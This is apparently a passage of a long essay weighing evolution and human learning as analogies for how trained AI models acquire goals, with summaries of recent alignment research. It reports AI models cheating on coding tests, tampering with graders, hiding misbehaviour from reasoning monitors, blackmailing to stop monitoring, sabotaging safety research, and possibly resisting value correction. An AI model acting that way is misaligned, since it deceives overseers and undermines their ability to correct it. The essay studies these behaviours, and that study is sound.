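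### Selection that follows a gradient

None of this is because selection works by random variation. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, took a single network with parameters x and error U(x), and added a small random number with variance σ² to every parameter. If the error fell, they kept the mutation. If it rose by ΔU, they kept the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. Uphill and downhill mutations turn up equally often, but the test rejects more of the uphill ones, so the network drifts downhill. When mutations are very small, the average path is

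d⟨x⟩/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U(x)

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The proof works for any network architecture and doesn't need a population. It does need an average over many independent runs, since any one run also contains random noise, and human evolution happened once. It also leaves out recombination and mutations that alter the network's structure.

*Evolution strategies* build the averaging into the algorithm. A program makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise εᵢ, scaled by σ, to the parameters of each, and records each copy's score Rᵢ. It then moves the original in the direction

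g = (1/Nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Suppose there is one parameter, the score rises by 3 for each unit increase in it, and σ is 0.1. Two copies with noise of +1 and −1 might score 10.3 and 9.7. Then g is (10.3 − 9.7)/(2 × 0.1) = 3, so the program has found the slope without calculus.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that the expected value of g is the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average score over all the networks in a small neighbourhood of the current one. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that the update approaches the ordinary gradient in large networks if the noise is small enough. They also trained a language model from scratch this way, with up to 1,048,576 variations per step.

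### Does evolution hack rewards less?

Recent experiments suggest that the two methods produce different behaviour even if they climb the same slope. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using only 30 variations per step. On an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent correct, while reinforcement learning raised it to 55.1 per cent at best.

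Qiu and colleagues also looked for *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. They trained the same model with a reward that depended only on how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. One method they compared was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the above-average ones more likely. GRPO models sometimes replied with a few meaningless symbols, though a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. Models trained by evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty.

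Qiu and colleagues suggest that smoothing explains the difference. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the parameters scores badly when averaged over nearby settings, though one that worked at all of them would presumably survive the averaging. The researchers concede that they have no direct evidence for this explanation, and the result comes from one model, one artificial reward and four runs per setting.

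Other evolutionary methods don't prevent reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls it a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and the high-scoring versions survive. One user found that the system had created a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it. A second AI agent checked each scoring rule for known loopholes before a run, but hacks were still common.

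Evolutionary methods and gradient descent also differ in their side effects. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks in turn and found that evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy. But evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 to 107 times as far, mostly in directions that made no difference to the task. The updates amount to a random walk in those directions, and the squared distance grows with the number of parameters and steps and shrinks as the population grows. This resembles genetic drift, in which neutral variants become common by chance, especially in small populations.

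The wandering may weaken a model's existing abilities. In the same experiment, accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 under GRPO, although evolution strategies scored higher on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models lost earlier skills, and it attributed the loss to large parameter changes. Ba and colleagues instead attribute those losses to overfitting on small training sets, and found that most of the movement in their own experiments had no effect on behaviour.

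They also found that GRPO narrows the range of problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on school mathematics did worse than the originals at getting at least one right answer in 16 or 32 tries. Evolution strategies improved this measure on average. So knowing the criterion isn't enough to predict a model's habits or which abilities it loses, because these can differ between methods with the same criterion and similar scores.

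### Learning that dies with the animal

Human brains changed little over the past ten thousand years, but human abilities grew enormously. Some people expect something similar with AI, where a trained system suddenly starts improving much faster than training improved it. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the growth in human abilities had a cause that AI development lacks.

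The cause lies in *within-lifetime learning*, what an animal's brain learns between birth and death. When most animals die, nearly all of this learning is lost, and only their genes reach the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for natural selection. Humans avoid some of the loss by teaching their children. Even if culture kept only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, humans began to pass on more of what they learned, and the learning itself did not suddenly become more powerful.

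Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on the scale that evolution did. Pope argues that to repeat the jump in human abilities that came with culture, they would have to give an inner learning process about a billion times more optimisation than the outer one and let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks AI could still advance quickly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data. But those routes would allow experiments along the way, and Pope expects them to produce a smaller jump than culture did.

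A reasonable reply is that language models are in a situation a little like the animals'. Developers normally leave a model's parameters fixed after release, so what it works out during a task is lost unless some program stores it. If thousands of copies could pool what they learned during tasks, their abilities might rise quickly without a new training run. Pope doubts that AI development has an unused resource anywhere near as large as the one culture released. The estimates support that doubt for systems that learned most of what they know in training, but less so for a future system that did most of its learning after release.

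Pope also uses within-lifetime learning against the argument about goals. Modern people's brains learned from scratch in the modern environment, so Pope counts them as a separate training run rather than as ancestral people moved to a new environment. This is right about brains, but a liking for sugar depends partly on genes that selection shaped in the ancestral environment and that now operate in the modern one. Whether humans are an example of a trained system meeting new conditions therefore depends on whether we compare the network to the genome or to the brain.

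### Breeding instead of natural selection

AI developers choose the training text, tasks and scoring, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, considers this the most important difference and thinks animal breeding would be a better comparison. He thinks people bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that, with careful breeders in charge throughout, the process would fail only far beyond current human abilities.

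Dogs are the obvious evidence. Most live peacefully with people, and many of the breeds that attack people most readily were bred to guard or fight. But dogs' early history is obscure, so a Russian experiment with foxes is a cleaner test. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. His team offered each pup food and tried to stroke it, then bred from the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.

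Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work, reported the results in 1999. The team classed pups as "elite" if they sought human contact, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. Elite pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes reacted to people, which gave the breeders plenty of genetic variation to select on.

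It is encouraging that the fox breeders selected for a visible response to a hand and got animals that approached people unprompted. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Biologists often attribute such changes to genes that affect several traits, as in Lande's table G. Kathryn Lord and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2020, noting that the foxes descended from Canadian farm stock and that some of the traits were older than the experiment.

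However, a capable AI might work out that it is being tested, which no fox could do. Selection for friendly answers could then favour a system that is friendly only when it expects to be graded. Also, no one has bred an animal more intelligent than humans, so Christiano's prediction about abilities far beyond the human range goes well past the evidence from dogs and foxes.

Breeding has gone wrong in ways that breeders didn't foresee. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and optimist, gives two examples. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, when they might have expected fewer births. Farmers who bred from the hen that laid the most eggs in each coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer eggs. The optimist replies that a breeder who thought carefully about the selection pressure could have predicted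 these results.

The later history of the hens supports the optimist, although in this case the problem was easy to identify because deaths are easy to count. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he selected whole families of hens for how well they did when caged together. Within a few generations, annual deaths in the shared cages fell from 68 to 9 per cent and egg production rose.

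Defenders of the evolution argument focus on faults that nobody measures. A tiger is bright orange, which is harmless as long as it hunts deer. Deer can't tell orange from green, so selection by deer could never have removed the color. Training may likewise leave a model with traits that no test detects and that matter only later. Defenders add that breeders know the range of temperaments of the animal they start with, while the inner workings of neural networks are still poorly understood.

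### Having the concept

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model can have a concept of what its trainers intend. By the time developers start training it to be honest, it has learned from millions of discussions of honesty and can usually recognise a lie. Training may then only need to connect this existing concept to the model's choices, which is much easier than building the concept from nothing.

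Humans had their drives before they had the concept of fitness, and selection has had only six or seven generations since Darwin to favour people who cared about fitness for its own sake. A language model acquires the relevant concept before most of the training meant to shape its conduct. The usual reply is that people learned about fitness and still didn't start wanting it. That shows that a concept doesn't replace existing motives by itself, but it is little evidence about what happens when training rewards a system that already has the concept.

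A more troubling reply is that a rich stock of concepts makes the intended goal's closest rivals available too, because the model also understands what graders tend to approve of. Whenever graders make mistakes, a system that aims at approval will outscore one that aims at honesty, and training will favour it.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* answers that developers can supply as much supervision as they like. Natural selection favored whatever produced more surviving offspring, whereas a language model is trained to match billions of examples. The pessimist points out that developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The optimist replies that this stage only steers abilities the model has already copied from human text, and often penalizes the model for straying far from them. This reply becomes weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning to create new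 abilities.

### Which conclusions the differences affect

The pessimist in the dialogue says of the differences between selection and gradient descent, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw." The optimist accepts the basic moral, that nobody should expect a system to want whatever its training rewarded. They disagree about whether developers can predict what it will want instead and choose the training accordingly.

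The defenders are right about the weak version of the argument, since no fact about gradient descent can change what happened with humans. But the differences between gradient descent and natural selection matter a good deal to the strong version, which relies on the human example to estimate the size of the mismatch. They also weaken the 2/3 estimate, which treated humanity and the next trained network as random draws from the same population.

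Pope's point about lost learning mainly concerns timing. It removes one reason to expect a sudden leap in ability, but a system that improved gradually could still have the wrong goals. Gradient descent's direct editing of parameters and larger supply of information affect how complicated a goal training can instil and how quickly it can remove a fault that shows up. They don't help with faults that never show up during training, because a million bits about which answers graders liked may include no information about how the model behaves when nobody is grading.

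One explanation for why humans don't pursue genetic fitness is that they evolved without being able to represent it as a goal. This explanation is weaker for language models, because they have concepts of the goals their developers intend. Anyone who predicts a similar mismatch in language models needs another explanation, and a serious candidate is the conflict between being honest and winning approval.

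Developers' control over the training environment affects the third premise, about new options. During training, they can expose a model to many of the situations it will meet after release, whereas evolution could not expose humans to contraception or supermarkets in advance. But developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to escape their control. They can only simulate one, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently when the opportunity is real.

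## What trained models show about proxies and learned goals

Researchers can already partly test a prediction drawn from the argument from evolution. If AI systems turn out like humans, they will learn proxies for their training criterion and keep pursuing them when conditions change, even if they understand what their developers intended. The rival prediction is that training can connect a model's choices to concepts it already has, such as honesty, so that the model stays honest in situations quite unlike any in its training.

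Both predictions imply that the model will behave well under its training conditions. To choose between them, we need cases where pursuing a proxy leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers classed dying and getting stuck as failures of ability, and counted them separately from failures in which the agent played competently but went to the wrong place.

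A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

The original training could not have taught the agent which goal was meant, because reaching the coin and reaching the wall earned the same reward in every level. Suppose instead that a share ε of the training levels had the coin in a random place. An agent that always ran for the wall would miss about 40 per cent of those coins and lose up to 0.4ε of reward per level on average, a loss that training could reduce. In Langosco's experiments, more varied training levels made the failure rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022)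 repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went after coins placed anywhere.

CoinRun therefore confirms the weak version of the argument from evolution, and shows how easily developers can fix a proxy once they identify it. It can't test the claim about understanding, because the agent had no concept of what a game designer might want, just as our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

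### When cheating spreads

Language models can usually tell what a programmer wants from a set of tests. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in other ways. They faked agreement with their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

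Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers measured misconduct with an automated auditor and two invented office scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system that would monitor the model. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, and it rose as the cheating became more frequent.

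The most informative result came from models trained with a short note in their instructions that included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also cheated, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never cheated.

In the experiment, the same kind of cheating earned the same reward, but what the model learned from it depended on what the cheating meant in context. Nothing in human evolution corresponds to this. Sugar had the same effect on our ancestors' survival whatever they thought about eating it. The experiment supports the view that a model's concepts affect which goals it learns. But without the note, the model's understanding seems to have made things worse, so the result isn't reassuring. A plausible explanation is that models have learned from human writing to associate cheating with untrustworthy characters.

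Jose and Stastny also tried to change that association in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. Models trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions did express those opinions after learning to cheat. The researchers conclude that such training can add a new association but does not easily override an old one.

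This is a problem for the rival prediction. If a model's answers can support an idea in every test without that idea determining what the model learns next, developers can't use those answers to tell whether training worked.

Cheating doesn't always spread this far. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat also sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model, but GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating showed no misconduct on the main test. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by another group in which the note in the instructions had no measurable benefit.

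Models can learn to cheat from a small amount of cheating in their training data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) used arithmetic puzzles for which they could check both whether a program passed its tests and whether its answer was correct. Models learned to cheat when just 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the puzzles.

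### When good conduct spreads

Training can also spread good behaviour. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measuring how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

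| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model discusses the problem with the user but takes no action itself. Training on these examples improved the model's own conduct as much as training on 28 times the amount of text about scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit, where training on the similar scenarios had not helped. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19 per cent when the researchers left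 out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave.

This is some of the best evidence for the rival prediction, because a model would have gained little from advising someone else if it had learned only to imitate the right action in familiar scenes. A model that had learned to apply a principle could use it in both settings.

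Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the blackmail and concluded that safety training had mostly used ordinary chats, leaving the model without guidance for tasks where it acted on its own. In their view, it then relied on what it had learned from human writing and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the blackmail wasn't a proxy that training had rewarded, so it is weak evidence for the mechanism in the argument from evolution.

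OpenAI researchers got a similar result with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to ordinary training a small share of conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations. Even when those conversations were all about health, it improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

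Other attempts have failed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both copies on mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In realistic chats and tasks the difference mostly disappeared, and on some tests the second copy behaved better.

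The content of the documents may partly explain the contrast with Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's own character and stories about admirable AIs, and cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. OpenAI's documents described various fictional AIs, and the later training included no safety examples that might have connected those characters to the model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different accounts of how they are meant to behave. Earlier documents can therefore change what a model learns from later examples, but nobody can yet reliably predict when they will.

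Lindsey, the head of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience rather than an experimental result, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates it. Anthropic trained that model on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

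### Is the score itself a goal?

A language model can understand that something is scoring its work, so it might come to pursue the score, which is its training criterion, at the expense of what the developers wanted the score to measure. The comparison with evolution leads us to expect the opposite failure, in which an AI system pursues something other than its training criterion.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume this will happen. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action *a* is

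Δθ = ηR∇log π(*a*)

where R is the reward and π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to that action. Reward only determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever computation led to the action. On Turner's view, a system that earns reward for tidying rooms may end up caring about tidy rooms, or about something else that led it to tidy them, without caring about reward.

The argument also explains why some ways of cheating never develop. Suppose a model cheats in a share q of its attempts, that cheating always scores 1, and that honest work scores 1 with probability s and otherwise 0. Its expected reward is q + (1 − q)s. The slope of this with respect to the log-odds of cheating is

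q(1 − q)(1 − s)

If q is zero, the slope is zero, however much reward cheating would bring. If honest work always fails, as in Jose and Stastny's tasks, s is zero, and the slope is about 0.01 when the model cheats once in a hundred attempts and 0.25 when it cheats half the time. The hints in their instructions mattered because a model has to try a cheat before training can reinforce it.

Turner is right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, but this is less reassuring for language models than for the CoinRun agent. Human writing contains many examples of people working out what an examiner wants, so a model trained on it will sometimes reason about its grader from the start. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, the training algorithm will reinforce it along with the answer.

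Cheating alone doesn't show that this has happened. A model that ends programs early may have learned a trick that it would use even where no one kept score. It would be better evidence if a model investigated an unfamiliar grader and invented a new way to fool it. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, in the OpenAI evaluation whose agents broke into the company Hugging Face. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. The investigation also recorded refusals, restraint and help that didn't benefit the helpers, which a single-minded pursuit of the score would not explain. Brennan and colleagues add that none of this establishes how the agents acquired the behaviour.

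In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Since the penalty applied only to what the models wrote, they may have learned only to leave certain thoughts out. The result is still worrying, because developers who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was solved.

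### How much does good behaviour prove?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution and ignore what can be learned from actual models. They argue that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and his coauthors reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work could likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody would think so without specific evidence.

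The cookie example leaves out the training. If an employer had watched hundreds of candidates and hired only those who brought cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of their generosity. But Barnett and colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares can't count only the evidence that supports their view. Their online appendix lists blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery as signs of alien motives. If such behaviour is evidence of bad goals, its absence must make those goals less likely.

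The two effects can differ in size, however. Suppose a model with the intended goals passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a model with other goals passes 95 per cent of the time. If someone initially thinks the two are equally likely, one failure should raise their probability of other goals to 83 per cent, while one pass should lower it only to 49 per cent. A thousand independent passes would nearly rule out other goals, but a thousand ordinary chats with the same model are far from independent tests. If either set of goals would make the model polite in chats, more chats add almost no evidence.

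One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. For example, a model can't carry out a long deception if it can't plan one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, holds a milder version of this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

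Models that behave well in familiar conditions can still misbehave in new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access to it. After the blackmail rate had fallen, researchers at Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records and hid a code change. OpenAI built new tests and safeguards before restoring limited access to its model. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can make AI safer by finding and correcting faults, though that method depends on the early failures being small enough to survive.

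### Observations that would separate the predictions

A useful experiment would put a model in a situation where the intended goal and its nearest rival lead to different actions. Researchers could give the model problems whose official answers contain a mistake and let it find those answers. An honest model would give the correct answer and point out the mistake, while one that pursued the score would copy the official answer. The mistake would also have to look accidental, since a model that suspected a test might be honest for that reason alone.

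Another experiment would be to train a model on ethical advice and then on coding tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that later training was aimed at harmless behaviour. They explicitly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues came closer to this experiment when they fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice after it had learned beneficial traits. It resisted the damage better than a comparison model, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the traits may not explain the difference. If good conduct survived long training on tasks that reward cheating, that would be strong evidence against the prediction from evolution.

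Researchers could also repeat this comparison on each new generation of models. If the gap between behavior in familiar and unfamiliar situations shrinks as models become more capable, understanding is helping them keep the intended goal. If the gap grows, the models are more like humans, who learned what genetic fitness was and still wanted other things. These measurements may become harder to interpret because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which is one reason the team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

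## How people acquire motives within a lifetime

Besides evolution, the way a single person grows up can serve as a guide to AI, since gradient descent is more like learning in a brain than like changes to a genome. In this comparison, the brain's reward signals correspond to training reward, and an adult's values correspond to learned goals. The argument then depends on whether people want the signals that shaped them, and their attitude to genetic fitness is no longer relevant.

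### What a reward signal does

In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used a formula from machine learning to explain the activity of neurons that release dopamine. They proposed that this activity tracks the *reward prediction error*, the gap between what an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The animal moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r. V(s) is the total future reward it expected in s, and V(s′) is what it expects now. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning then adds a fraction α of the error δ to the old expectation, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

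In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which is worth a reward of 1. The first time, the mouse expects nothing, so the prediction error δ is 1. If the learning rate α is 0.5, the value of the sound rises to 0.5. The second time, δ is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many repetitions, the value is close to 1 and δ is close to zero, although the reward is still 1. If the cheese then fails to arrive, δ is close to −1.

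Now suppose a light comes on before the sound. No cheese arrives between the light and the sound, so r is 0, but with γ at 0.9 the error is 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9. The light gains value because it leads to something that already has value. Banknotes presumably gain value for people in the same way. Schultz's recordings from monkeys fit the formula well. The monkeys' dopamine neurons first responded to unexpected juice, later responded to the cue that predicted it, and went quiet when the expected juice didn't come.

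### Many small values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values, *shard theory*, on this kind of learning. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a view of alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and similar thoughts come more readily afterwards. Years of such events leave an adult with many partly separate values, each strongest in the kind of situation that formed it.

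Turner, writing as TurnTrout, uses a trip to a pizza shop to explain why people don't simply end up valuing reward. On the way, you think that it will be fun to see your friends and that the shop is nearby. The taste of the pizza then strengthens those thoughts, which are about friends and pizza rather than reward. Someone who ate while thinking about how much the pizza would activate their reward circuits might gradually come to care about reward itself, but few people think this way while eating.

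People also tend to protect the values they have formed. A woman who loves her dog refuses a device that would stimulate her reward circuits, because she can foresee that it would leave her indifferent to the dog. Researchers call such direct stimulation *wireheading*, and Turner thinks most people avoid it for reasons like this. The human case supports his view that an AI will not necessarily come to pursue its reward.

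This reasoning is encouraging for anyone who worries about AIs seizing their own reward, but it also implies that the woman would refuse a pill that took away her love of the dog. In a note to Turner's essay, Pope remarks that an AI might want control of the reward button just to stop anyone from changing its values. If AI systems resemble people in this way, a system that developers have given a wrong value may not let them correct it.

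Turner limits the argument to learning algorithms that don't plan with a model of the world. People do plan this way, so their behaviour isn't a clean test of the argument. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with psychology and finds that it fits conditioning well but neglects top-down influences on what people value. Someone who reads a book about slaughterhouses may immediately give up meat in every restaurant, even those where they always enjoyed it. One argument can change how a person behaves even where the rewards haven't changed, which is hard to explain if values depend mainly on past rewards in similar situations.

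### Electrodes, heroin and refusal

James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that rats would press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some that had only a short time each day to eat spent that time pressing the lever instead. But rats don't know what the lever will do to them, so they can't refuse to press it for the reason Turner gives.

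Russell Portenoy and colleagues described an unusually clear human case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's brain to treat chronic pain, and she found that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself for whole days, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back. She still had her other values and tried to resist because of them, as shard theory would lead us to expect, but she kept returning to the stimulation.

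Drugs may act directly on the prediction error. In 2004 A. David Redish proposed that cocaine and similar drugs add a surge of dopamine, D, that learning cannot cancel, so the error never falls below D. If D and the learning rate α are both 0.5, the value of taking the drug rises by at least 0.25 every time, without limit. This would explain how someone can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. The model also implies that once an animal has learned that a tone predicts cocaine, a light added to the tone should keep gaining value. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007. The rats learned little about the light, just as they would have with food, so the model is at best incomplete.

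Most addictions are less absolute than the woman's addiction to her electrode. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had returned from Vietnam, where about a fifth of enlisted men had become addicted to narcotics. Nearly half of those men tried narcotics again at home, but only about 5 per cent were addicted again in their first year back. Heroin was more expensive and weaker in the United States, which must explain part of the low rate. Still, the result fits the idea that a craving is tied to the situation in which it formed.

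People who have never taken heroin mostly don't seek it out, however rewarding it might be. Turner contrasts them with idealised algorithms that try every action until they know its value. Such an algorithm would eventually cross the world to get cocaine, whereas a cautious person can avoid the drug for life and so never have their motives reshaped by it. This protection may not extend to AI systems, because a model in training makes a huge number of attempts and some will find shortcuts to reward, as happened with the coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The human evidence is therefore most encouraging about systems that understand a shortcut before they first try it.

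Philosophers often suppose that hardly anyone would plug into a machine that supplied perfect but false experiences. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Forty-six per cent wanted to stay. If people refuse to plug in partly because they prefer the life they have, their refusal is weaker evidence that they care about something beyond experience.

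Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure is probably different from the learning signal, so this preference doesn't make people reward seekers in the technical sense. But it suggests that some values are much more like wireheading than others, since hardly any parent would give up their child's health for a pleasant false belief that the child was well.

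De Font-Reaulx explains the refusal differently, treating reward signals as evidence about a quantity the mind tries to estimate, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. On this account, stimulating your own reward circuits would be like creating an optical illusion, which you can discount once you know its source. Reflection can also correct an estimate directly, as when you want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

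An AI that treated reward as evidence would be easier to correct than one that only protected its existing values, because it would have a reason to welcome better evidence. But Portenoy's patient is a problem for this account, because she knew exactly where her sensations came from. De Font-Reaulx also notes that learning goes wrong if the signal is systematically misleading. For example, a person whose only evidence about healthy eating was the taste of sugar would never learn what healthy eating is.

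### Innate drives that steer a general learner

Shard theory describes how rewards become values. The values a person acquires depend heavily on what the brain rewards, a question the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has studied for several years.

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out almost blank and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce innate rewards, such as the relief of eating when hungry. According to an essay on the theory in the magazine Asterisk, rewards for survival or reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards for warmth, play and exploration. Squirrels learn to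 bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

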